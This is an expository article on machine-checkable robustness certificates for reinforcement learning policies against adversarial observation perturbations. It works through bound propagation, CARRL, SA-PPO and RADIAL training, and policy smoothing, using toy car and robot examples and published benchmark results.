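# Reinforcement learning policies with machine-checkable certificates of adversarial robustness

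## What a robustness certificate for a policy states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and repeats. Training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and researchers have trained such policies for video games, robot control and autonomous driving.

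A small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input, called an adversarial perturbation, can produce a large change in its output. In a policy, the damage can accumulate because each bad action affects the situation in which the agent must act next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an attacker to make small changes to the observations of simulated legged robots, and the robots ended up moving away from their goal.

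A robustness certificate is a mathematical object that a program can check to confirm that no attacker of a stated kind can push a policy's reward, or its safety, below a stated level. That level is called the certified bound, to distinguish it from the level measured by running known attacks. Certificates differ a great deal in scope. Some cover a single choice of action, while others cover a whole run of the task. Some hold only inside a model of the world that is a neural network fitted to data.

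### A car in its lane

A car that has to keep to the middle of its lane illustrates most of the ideas. Its state s is its distance from the centre line in metres, positive to the right. Its action a is a sideways correction, also in metres. The transition function gives the next state, here s′ = s + a. The reward for a step is −|s′|, which falls as the car moves away from the centre. The policy a = −s returns the car to the centre in one step. An episode is one run of the task, which here lasts ten steps and starts from the centre. If nobody interferes, the car never leaves the centre line and the total reward is 0, the best possible.

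The general version of this set-up is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because transitions can be random, researchers rate a policy π by its expected total reward, R(π). Real tasks are also much larger than the car example. "Ant", a simulated four-legged robot and a standard test in this literature, has a state made up of 111 numbers.

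### The observation adversary

Now suppose somebody tampers with the car's position sensor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its standard definition in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The observation adversary is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from the true s, so a false GPS reading affects the car's motion only through the car's response to it. An adversary with no limits would make the problem trivial, so ν(s) must lie in a perturbation set B(s), usually all the states within a radius ε of s.

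For the car, let ε be 0.1. The sensor reports s + δ, with δ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the policy responds with −(s + δ). The next state is s − (s + δ) = −δ, so no attack within this bound can put the car more than ten centimetres off centre.

The same ε can describe very different attackers, depending on the norm and on whether ε limits each step or the whole episode. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may shift every coordinate of the state by up to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) allows an ℓ2 change of up to ε at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives the attacker one budget for the entire episode. An attacker who uses the full ε at each of 100 steps would need an ℓ2 episode budget of 10ε.

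This kind of attacker knows the policy completely but can change only the observations. An attack on actions changes the action after the policy has chosen it, for example by jerking the steering wheel. An attack on dynamics changes the road or the car, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes versions that inject forces or shift physical parameters. The corresponding theory, robust Markov decision processes, takes the worst case over transition functions. Other attacks happen during training, such as falsifying rewards, and *RoAd-RL* (2026) lists several such forms of poisoning. A certificate against an observation adversary covers none of these attacks, but it does cover ordinary sensor error that stays inside B(s).

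### Two guarantees

A per-decision certificate covers a single choice of action. Wu and colleagues define it as a guarantee that π(s + δ) = π(s) for every perturbation δ of size at most ε, which means that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action in state s. This definition suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as left, straight and right. When actions are continuous, almost any change in the observation changes the action slightly, so the natural counterpart is a limit on how far the action can move.

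An episode-level certificate concerns the accumulated result of many steps. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, write the property as

R(π) − R(π∘ν) < Δ for every allowed adversary ν,

where π∘ν is the policy acting on altered observations. No allowed adversary, in other words, lowers the episode's expected reward by more than Δ. The property takes the worst case over attackers but the average over chance events in the environment, so a certified policy can still have a terrible episode now and then. Li and colleagues try to deal with this by certifying a risk-averse measure of reward, which also penalises variance. Other certificates leave reward aside and guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state.

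A policy can have either guarantee and still perform badly. It can choose the same wrong action under every perturbation. Its reward can also fall only slightly under attack because it was low to begin with, so Δ is useful only alongside R(π). Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained one Ant policy against a strong adversary and another in the ordinary way. The adversarially trained policy earned 1,709 with no attack and 1,648 under the worst of six attacks, while the ordinary policy earned 5,381 with no attack.

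The guarantee for a single decision depends only on the network and the perturbation set, but the guarantee for an episode also depends on how actions change the state. Suppose the same car is on a badly cambered road that doubles any offset, so that s′ = 2s + a. The policy and the attacker are unchanged, and the steering is still wrong by at most 0.1 at each step. But the next state is now s − δ, so the errors can add up to 0.1 after one step, 0.2 after two and a full metre after ten. The worst total loss is 5.5, compared with 1 on the flat road.

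If perturbations never changed the policy's action in any state the agent could reach, the attacker would achieve nothing and the environment would not matter. For policies whose actions can change, Zhang and colleagues proved a general inequality that does not require a transition function. The loss is at most α times the largest shift that a perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 in total discounted reward. The inequality is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. A useful Δ normally requires a description of the environment. If nobody can write one down, the method has to learn it, as Yang and colleagues' CAROL does.

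### Why surviving known attacks is not a proof

An attack and a certificate approach the worst case from opposite sides:

certified bound ≤ worst-case reward ≤ reward under any attack tried so far.

An attack that drives the reward down to 1,000 shows that the worst case is 1,000 or lower. How much lower, it cannot show. The ordinary Ant policy of Li and colleagues is a good illustration, since all of these results belong to one policy and one ε:

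| Attack on the observations | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 5,381 |
| Random noise | 5,329 |
| Critic-based attack | 4,696 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,097 |
| Learned adversary (SA-RL) | −1,398 |
| Learned adversary (PA-AD) | −3,107 |

A tester who stopped after the critic-based attack would have reported a loss of 13%. Tests with weak attacks can also understate the losses of policies trained for robustness. In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained with a robustness penalty earned 4,292 on Ant without attack and at least 3,412 under five existing attacks. The newly learned attacker reduced this to 2,511.

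For a fixed policy, finding the strongest adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the agent's loss. On a small grid, one can solve this problem exactly to get the true worst case, but on Ant one can only train another neural network and hope that it comes close. This is why the word "optimal" is in quotation marks in the 2021 paper.

Image classification has the same difficulty, even though it doesn't involve many steps. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after an attack with 200 optimisation steps and ten restarts. Exhaustive search then found an equally small perturbation that made the network classify it as a two. The formal-methods literature calls the search for failures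 falsification, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find any does not prove that there are none.

### Bounding a network by hand

A verifier covers every perturbation at once by passing the whole set of possible inputs through the network to compute a set that contains every possible output. This method is called bound propagation. Its simplest version describes each set with intervals, giving each number a lower and an upper limit.

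*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network that can serve as the car's policy once the signs of its output weights are reversed. It has two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(−s), and the output is a = h₂ − h₁, which equals −s for any s.

Take a true offset of 0.2 and, to keep the arithmetic visible, a radius of 0.3. The calculation has four steps.

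1. The observation lies in [−0.1, 0.5].
2. Before activation, the neurons' inputs lie in [−0.1, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0.1].
3. ReLU cuts off the negative parts, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and h₂ in [0, 0.1].
4. The smallest possible value of h₂ − h₁ is 0 − 0.5 and the largest is 0.1 − 0, so a lies in [−0.5, 0.1].

That happens to be the exact range of −s. Larger networks repeat the same two operations at each layer. For a layer with weights W and bias b, Gowal and colleagues take intervals with centre μ and half-width r and compute the new centre as Wμ + b and the new half-width as |W|r. The whole computation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. If the network scores a list of actions, and the lower limit of the preferred action's score is above the upper limits of all the others, the preference cannot change anywhere in the set, which gives a per-decision certificate.

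Interval bounds are exact only for some networks, though. If one output weight changes sign, so that the network computes h₁ + h₂ = |s|, the intervals give [0, 0.6], while the true range is [0, 0.5]. The bound is loose because each neuron is bounded separately, although only one of the two can be positive at a time. Over many layers, this looseness can make the bounds useless. Gowal and colleagues found that training can remove much of it. Networks trained to keep their interval bounds tight reached better verified accuracy than networks trained with more elaborate bounds.

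### Why the bounds loosen over steps

An episode-level certificate has to repeat the calculation at every step, alternating between the policy and the transition function. If there is no attacker and the car starts anywhere in [−1, 1] on the flat road, the true next state is s + a = s − s = 0. Interval arithmetic first computes that a lies in [−1, 1], then adds the two intervals and gets [−2, 2]. The next step gives [−4, 4]. After ten steps, the computed bound only places the car within 1,024 metres of the centre line.

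The addition wrongly treats s and a as unrelated, although a depends on s. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that feeding a controller's full output range into the dynamics amounts to treating the controller as an adversary. If the car again starts from the centre with sensor errors of up to 0.1, intervals bound its ten-step loss by 203.6, when the true maximum is 1. That bound is exactly the worst loss of a different policy, a = s, which steers away from the centre, and interval analysis gives both policies the same bound.

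The bound of 203.6 is still correct. Verifiers of this kind are sound, meaning that whatever they certify is true, but they are not complete, so they can fail to certify a true claim. For example, an interval verifier can only return "unknown" on whether the loss stays below 2. A failed certificate is therefore not evidence that an attack exists.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) tighten the bounds with CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN bounds each neuron's activation between two straight lines and propagates these bounds back to the input, so the output bounds are linear functions of s. For the car, lines of slope ½ give −s − ½ ≤ a ≤ −s + ½. Adding s shows that s + a lies in [−½, ½], whereas interval bounds gave [−2, 2].

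A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so exact solvers such as Reluplex split the problem into cases based on which neurons are active. In both of the car's cases, a equals −s, so an exact solver given the policy and the transition function together would find the true answer, 0.

Exact verification can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes exact verification NP-hard, and nobody expects an algorithm that is both exact and fast on every network. Their solver handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. In 2018, CROWN could compute linear bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the computation needed for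 linear bounds grows with the number of inputs, while that for interval bounds does not.

As a compromise, many tools split the input region into pieces. If the car's range [−1, 1] is split into twenty pieces of width 0.1, plain interval arithmetic bounds the next state within [−0.1, 0.1]. Splitting each of Ant's 111 dimensions into twenty would produce 20¹¹¹ pieces.

### How far the tools have come

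Verification of single networks is now an organised field with common file formats and a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The field's tools apply more or less directly to per-decision certificates, since checking one decision involves only one network.

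Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (July 2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort the methods by whether verification is formal or probabilistic, whether it is step-wise or multi-step, and how strong the guarantee is. They judge the step-wise tools the most mature. They found no standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. Only three tools in their table are multi-step, and they list all three as providing safety guarantees, not robustness guarantees. The table understates what exists because it omits the reward certificates of CROP and CAROL. The shortage of multi-step robustness tools still matters because, as they point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an accident as small errors compound.

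### The five parts of a certificate

A reader who meets the claim that a policy is certifiably robust needs five pieces of information before the claim means anything:

- The property, which may be an unchanged action, a limit Δ on the lost reward, or a set of unsafe states that the agent never enters.
- The adversary, with its perturbation set, the norm and radius ε, and whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode.
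- The environment model. A per-decision certificate needs none. An episode-level certificate may rest on known equations, on a simulator, or on a learned environment model, in which case it also has to allow for model error, the distance between the model's prediction and what the environment does.
- The horizon, which is the number of steps covered.
- The checker, the program that confirms the certificate. It may be the verifier itself or a separate proof checker, which confirms the verifier's result without trusting the verifier.

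For the car on the flat road, the certified property is a total loss of at most 1 over a horizon of ten steps. It assumes that the adversary falsifies each reading by at most 0.1 and that the environment follows the model s′ = s + a. Anyone can check the certificate by redoing a line of algebra. If the real road has the camber, the car can lose 5.5 even though the algebra is correct, because the model no longer describes the road.

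## CARRL: certifying one decision at a time

When a verifier finds that an attacker might be able to change a policy's action, the agent still has to choose an action at that step. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) proposed using the verifier's bounds to make that choice in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CARRL, runs on top of a trained policy while the agent acts, so it requires no retraining. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) extended it in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

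CARRL starts from a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that scores each action on a short list. The score Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An ordinary DQN agent takes the action with the highest score at the observed state ŝ. But if an attacker can move the observation by up to ε, the true state could be anywhere within ε of ŝ. CARRL therefore uses bound propagation to compute Q_l(ŝ, a), a lower bound on the network's score for action a across that region, and takes the action with the largest Q_l.

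The bounds come from Fast-Lin, a method that CROWN later generalised. Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU whose input could have either sign between two parallel lines, which yields a linear function A·s + c that lies below Q throughout the region. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the minimum of that function is

Q_l(ŝ, a) = A·ŝ + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|Aᵢ|,

where A and c differ from action to action. Each input has its own εᵢ, so a designer can allow for an error in a pedestrian's position and none in the robot's own goal.

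### A robot and a pedestrian

Suppose a robot's sensor places a pedestrian x = 0.6 metres to the side of its path. The robot can go straight or swerve, and its network computes

Q(x, straight) = 1 − 6·ReLU(0.5 − x)

Q(x, swerve) = 0.8 − ReLU(0.5 − x).

At the observed distance the ReLU is 0, so going straight is worth 1 and swerving 0.8. An ordinary DQN agent goes straight.

Now let ε be 0.2. The true distance lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the ReLU's input lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Fast-Lin's upper line for the ReLU is ¼(0.8 − x), and substituting it gives lower bounds of 1.5x − 0.2 for going straight and 0.25x + 0.6 for swerving.

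| Action | Q at x = 0.6 | Linear bound at x = 0.6 | Deduction ε·\|A\| | Q_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Swerve | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The CARRL agent swerves. If the pedestrian is really at 0.4 metres, going straight is worth only 0.4.

The 2020 version of CARRL adds a certificate, which limits how far the chosen action can fall short of the best action for the true state:

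Q(s, best action) − Q(s, chosen action) ≤ max over a of Q_u(ŝ, a) − Q_l(ŝ, chosen action),

where Q_u is an upper bound computed in the same way. This differs from a guarantee that the action stays the same. An attacker may well change what a CARRL agent does, and the certificate limits the cost in estimated value.

In the example, the largest Q_u is 1.45, so the certificate allows a shortfall of 0.75, although the true shortfall is never more than 0.2. Part of the gap arises because the formula compares the best case for one action with the worst case for another, even though the two occur at different distances, so even exact bounds would give 0.3. The rest comes from Fast-Lin's lower line, which lets the ReLU's output fall to −0.075 even though a ReLU's output is never negative. Everett and colleagues attribute much of CARRL's excess caution at large radii to this effect and suggest CROWN's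 adjustable lines as a remedy.

### The experiments and the price of caution

The main test was a simulation in which a robot moved at one metre per second past another moving agent. The robot chose among 11 changes of heading and received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. The attacker could falsify only the other agent's position, by up to 0.23 metres. The baseline was the same DQN without CARRL. The network had two layers of 64 units. Collisions fell as the defence's radius grew. Under attack, the reward rose until the radius reached about 0.1, then dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At a radius of 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

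In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. An attack of size 0.075 cut the DQN's total reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with a radius of 0.1 brought it back to 200. The 2019 experiments instead used random noise of up to 0.25, which lowered the reward from 199 to 141. CARRL raised it to 180.

The third task was the Atari game Pong, in which the attacker shifted the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. Moving only the ball allows far fewer perturbations than making any small change to the pixels, so Everett and colleagues could run the network on every possible ball position instead of computing bounds. The reward peaked when the defence's radius roughly matched the attacker's.

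The bounds were fast enough to compute for networks this small, taking 1.85 milliseconds in the collision task compared with 0.30 for an ordinary forward pass. Tighter bounds from linear programming led to the same action more than 99% of the time at radii below 0.1. The attacks were fairly weak, though. They changed the observation to make the *undefended* DQN choose its worst action, so the recovered rewards provide little evidence of how well CARRL would perform against an attacker who knows it is running.

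Lütjens and colleagues found that CARRL's caution reduced reward only marginally in the collision task when there was no attack. Later comparisons were less favourable. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) reports that, without an attack, CARRL scored 849 on the Atari game BankHeist and 26,510 on RoadRunner, against 1,349 and 44,501 for a policy trained with a method called RADIAL. Under attack on BankHeist, CARRL's score fell only to 790 at worst, but RADIAL's worst score was still higher, at 997. In a highway-driving simulation, CARRL's score fell from 24.4 to 4.9 under an attack that maximises the change in the policy's action.

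### The same bounds in training

CARRL uses the network as it is, however loose its bounds. The alternative is to train a network to have tight bounds. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 with a family of methods whose names begin with SA, for "state-adversarial". The best known is SA-PPO, which modifies PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies with continuous actions. At each state visited in training, SA-PPO computes an upper bound on how far a perturbation could move the policy's average action. It adds this bound to the training loss as a penalty, so the policy learns to respond less sharply to small changes.

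On the simulated Humanoid robot, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 5,271 without attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. SA-PPO earned 6,401 and 4,690, so robustness did not lower the reward without attack there. A version of SA-PPO that searched for bad perturbations instead of using the upper bound earned 6,074 under attack, and it also beat the bound-based version on the other two robots tested. Training on guaranteed bounds therefore does not always give the highest reward under attack, even if it makes the policy easier to certify.

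RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, applies interval bounds to the training loss itself:

L = κ·L_nom + (1 − κ)·L_adv.

L_nom is the ordinary loss, and κ sets the balance between L_nom and L_adv. For PPO, L_adv is an upper bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, so RADIAL computes the bound using the lowest probability that a perturbation could give to a good action and the highest that it could give to a bad one. For a DQN, L_adv penalises overlap between the value intervals of different actions, and the penalty is larger where confusing two actions would lose more reward.

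On RoadRunner, RADIAL and Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN both earned about 44,000 under attacks of size 1/255, the size used in training. At 5/255, RADIAL earned 23,820 and SA-DQN 3,350. But robust training sometimes lowered the reward earned without attack. On the Half Cheetah robot, ordinary PPO earned 5,566 without attack, RADIAL 4,724 and SA-PPO 4,175.

Papers on image classification often call this kind of training a "certified defense". Oikarinen and colleagues refuse to use the term because such methods "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". Training tightens the bounds at states the agent visited, so the verifier has to run again at each new state, as it does at every step in CARRL. They also warn that "certified defense" may sound very convincing to a non-expert.

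They did try to estimate the worst case over an episode. The obvious method uses output bounds to list every action an attacker might cause, then follows every resulting branch in the simulator. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, the lowest total reward found is a true lower bound, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Their greedy worst-case reward follows a single branch by taking, at each step, the action with the lowest estimated value among those the attacker might cause.

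Choosing greedily makes the computation linear in the number of steps but gives up the guarantee. The greedy choice can miss a worse sequence, such as one that starts with a harmless-looking action and leads to low reward later. It can also be too pessimistic, because loose bounds include actions that no real perturbation can cause. In a small test on Freeway, the greedy worst-case reward matched the exhaustive one at three attack sizes and was too high in three of 40 episodes at two others. On Pong, one ordinarily trained policy kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, while its greedy worst-case reward was −21, the lowest score possible. Its true worst-case reward could be anywhere between the two.

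### Why the guarantees do not add up to an episode

Q estimates the whole future reward on the assumption that the agent acts optimally on true observations after the current step. The robot's lower bound of 0.7 for swerving therefore covers one corrupted reading followed by accurate ones. If the attacker continues, Q_l does not guarantee that the robot will collect at least 0.7.

One can try adding up the certificates instead. If every decision falls short of the best one by at most g, the total discounted loss is at most g/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01 per decision allows a total loss of 1, which is the entire reward for reaching the goal in the collision task. The bound also requires a g that holds in every state the attacker could steer the agent into, and this g is unknown at the start because CARRL computes its certificates as the agent acts.

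Policies with continuous actions have the same problem. SA-PPO's bounds can show that a perturbation changes the steering by at most 0.1 in a given state, but the car on the cambered road was a metre off centre after ten errors of that size.

For policies with few possible actions, researchers often report the share of chosen actions that no allowed perturbation can change. The per-decision certificates cover a whole run only if this share is 100% along the run, which SA-DQN achieved on Pong and Freeway for perturbations of up to 1/255. A lower share guarantees very little. On RoadRunner, 60% of SA-DQN's actions were certified, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0.

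A few changed actions can sharply lower a policy's score. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) attacked several policies at selected moments in a highway simulation, where each policy scored about 22 when not attacked. Only 5% of the attacks on RADIAL changed its action, but its score fell to 4.16. One of their own policies changed its action in 60% of attacks and still scored 20.1. It had learned to avoid situations where a wrong action would do a lot of harm, which a count of unchanged actions cannot measure.

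A more basic problem with CARRL in particular is that Q is itself a neural network's estimate, and the verifier can bound that estimate correctly even when it is wrong. The proofs assume that training has found the optimal value function. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that it will not have, and suggest widening the bounds by α on each side if the network is known to be within α of the optimal values. This would add 2α to the certified shortfall without changing the agent's choice of action, but nobody has a general way to find α. The error probably matters in practice. Lütjens and colleagues think the robot ran away at large radii partly because the enlarged region included states far from the training data, where the estimates were poor.

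### Single-step verification in 2025 and 2026

In the several years since CARRL, the training methods that followed it have become standard points of comparison. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats SA regularisation and RADIAL as two of the main regularisation approaches, along with WocaR-RL, which also trains an estimate of worst-case value. Verifiers have changed much more. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report entries from eleven teams, up from eight in 2025. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with a search that splits hard cases into smaller ones. A Stony Brook team built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

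The competition's networks range from small test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. They include aircraft collision-avoidance networks and an image-based controller for taxiing aircraft. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, appear only in small versions. The two in the dedicated vision benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The time limits are also long for a robot, at 100 seconds per transformer query and an average of 20 minutes per query on the largest classifier. These tools can check a policy's decisions before deployment, but an agent that has to act every few milliseconds still needs a small network or loose bounds.

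Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on reinforcement learning policies for Cartpole, a lunar lander and two aircraft tasks, all with discrete actions and fully connected ReLU networks. Bound-propagation tools scaled better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Policies with memory remain much harder to verify because their next action depends on an internal state as well as the current observation. Most tools either don't account for how that state arose or allow internal states that no real history could produce.

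## Policy smoothing: certifying total reward by adding noise

If a guarantee about a whole episode requires the policy's actions to stay the same, an attacker can break it by changing a single action, even if the change does no harm. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is moving away from it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) avoided this problem in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* by bounding the total reward directly. Their method adds random noise to everything the policy observes, then measures how well the noisy policy does over thousands of episodes.

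At each step, the agent adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the observation and passes the result to the policy. The guarantee applies to this "smoothed" policy, not the original one.

The attacker alters the observations before the agent adds the noise. It has one ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode, meaning the squared ℓ2 norms of all the perturbations may add up to at most B². The attacker can spread this budget evenly or save it for a critical moment. Each perturbation can depend on the current state and on all earlier states, actions and noise, but not on the noise that the agent is about to draw.

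Take the car on the flat road, with σ = 0.2 metres. The smoothed policy steers by −(s + noise), so after each step the car is off centre by exactly the size of the latest noise. Count an episode as a success if the car stays within 56 centimetres of the centre line for all ten steps. Without an attacker, it succeeds 95% of the time. An attacker with a budget of B = 0.1 can shift a reading by at most 10 centimetres, which is half of what the noise typically does anyway, so the attack cannot change the odds very much. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues says how much:

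P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here p is the probability of success without an attack, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the car, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645 and B/σ = 0.5, so the bound is Φ(1.145) = 0.874, which means no attacker with this budget can bring the success rate below 87.4%.

### The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma

The bound comes from the theory of hypothesis testing. Suppose there is only one reading. With noise added, it follows a bell curve, and the attacker shifts that curve upwards by B without changing its width. The bound is the lowest success rate the policy could have under the shifted curve if we know only that it succeeds with probability p under the original one.

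The worst case, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), is a policy that succeeds on exactly those readings that the attack makes relatively rare. For two bell curves, these are all the readings below some threshold. The threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p), because the noise falls below that value with probability p. After the attack, the noise has to fall below σΦ⁻¹(p) − B, which happens with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

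Researchers had already used this argument to certify image classifiers, but it doesn't carry over directly to an episode. The agent's first action can reveal something about the first step's noise, and the attacker can use this to choose the second perturbation. The episode's noisy observations, taken together, then no longer follow a shifted bell curve.

Kumar and colleagues proved a version of the lemma that holds for such an adaptive attacker. It compares every attacker with a very simple one, who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation and then stops. Take any outcome that has probability p without an attack. Under any adaptive attacker with budget B, its probability is at least as high as the simple attacker would leave it in the worst possible game. The proof has four steps:

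1. Random choices do not help the attacker, because some fixed sequence of choices does at least as much damage as the average.
2. Leaving part of the budget unspent does not help either, so the proof can assume that the attacker spends all of it.
3. The noise has the same spread in every direction. In the worst case, the damage from the last two perturbations therefore depends only on their combined length, and the attacker could do equally well with one perturbation of that length at the earlier step.
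4. Repeating the third step moves the whole budget back to the first observation, where the calculation for a single reading applies.

The simple attacker is the worst case only across all possible games with the same p, including contrived ones in which the first number the agent sees decides the outcome, so a real attacker need not strike at the start. Kumar and colleagues constructed such a contrived game in which the bound holds with equality, so no better formula is possible without further information about the game.

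The two roads show how much that information can matter. On the flat road, the best attack lowers the car's success rate only from 95% to 94.4%. On the cambered road, errors add up. Suppose success there means finishing no more than 1.04 metres to the right of the centre line, which also has a probability of 95% without an attack. An attacker who shifts each of the ten readings 3.2 centimetres to the left uses a budget of 0.1 and lowers the success rate to 87.4%, which equals the bound. The formula doesn't take the road into account, so its bound has to hold for both.

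### From success rates to total reward

Most tasks have more than two possible scores. For these, the method treats "the total reward exceeds x" as a separate success for every threshold x, bounds the probability of each, and adds up the bounds. In Cartpole, the expected reward is the sum, over 200 steps, of the probability that the pole is still up.

The probabilities without an attack have to be estimated by sampling, so Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy episodes per task without an attacker and calculated a lower limit with 95% confidence. If the car succeeded in 9,500 of 10,000 episodes, the lower limit on p would be 94.6%, and the certified success rate would drop from 87.4% to a little under 87%.

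The choice of statistical method matters more when the budget is large. If an agent succeeded in all 10,000 episodes, the Clopper-Pearson method, which estimates one probability at a time, gives a lower bound of 99.97% on p, and the certified success rate for B = 2σ is 92%. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once, but its lower bound at each threshold is 1.4 percentage points below the observed frequency, so the certified success rate is only 58%.

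### What a program can check

A policy-smoothing certificate consists of σ, B, a confidence level and the list of total rewards from the sampled episodes. A program can recompute the bound from these almost instantly. But the list doesn't prove that the rewards came from this policy in this environment. To confirm that, a checker would have to run new episodes, and it would get a slightly different bound.

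The certificate is therefore machine-checkable in a weaker sense than one from bound propagation. An interval calculation covers every perturbation with certainty, and repeating it gives the same answer. The sampling procedure gives a valid bound at least 95% of the time, so a few of its certificates may be wrong.

The method requires neither the policy's weights nor equations for the environment. The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and when the next state depends on the whole history. However, the user must be able to restart the environment thousands of times under the same conditions, which is practical in a simulator. At the speeds that Kumar and colleagues report for one graphics card, 10,000 episodes take about half an hour or less for Cartpole and 11 to 13 hours for full games of Pong. Researchers who compute confidence bounds from trials on real robots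 have far fewer runs to work with. If the samples come from a simulator, the certificate holds only for the simulator, and p may be lower in the real system.

### Four tasks and one failure

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, Mountain Car and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. The action in Mountain Car is a continuous acceleration, so the method is not limited to discrete actions. They shortened Pong to a single point, which takes about 100 steps, and Freeway to 250 steps. They trained the policies with noise to teach them to cope with it.

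For comparison, ordinary policies were tested against an attacker that saves its budget for steps where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. On Cartpole and one-point Pong, they earned less than the smoothed policies were guaranteed to earn under any attack with the same budget. This is good evidence that the certificates are strong enough to be useful on these tasks.

In a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points, the smoothed policy's guaranteed reward was no longer higher than the ordinary policy's measured reward. The bound has to hold even for games in which one perturbation ruins all future rewards, but each new point in Pong depends very little on the last. To lower the average score, an attacker has to attack many separate points, and the budget needed grows with the square root of their number. The noise the policy can tolerate stays the same, so the certificate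 becomes less informative as the game gets longer.

### Is this attacker weaker than CAROL's?

Yang and colleagues describe this attack model as weaker than the one in CAROL, their method for certifying reward on a learned model, which is true for attacks that last many steps. CAROL's attacker can shift every coordinate of the state by up to ε at every step. Over T steps with d coordinates, the total perturbation can reach an ℓ2 norm of ε√(dT), or about 105ε for 100 steps of Ant, which has 111 coordinates. To cover this attacker and keep B/σ at 0.5, σ would have to be about 210ε, and a policy probably couldn't walk with that much noise.

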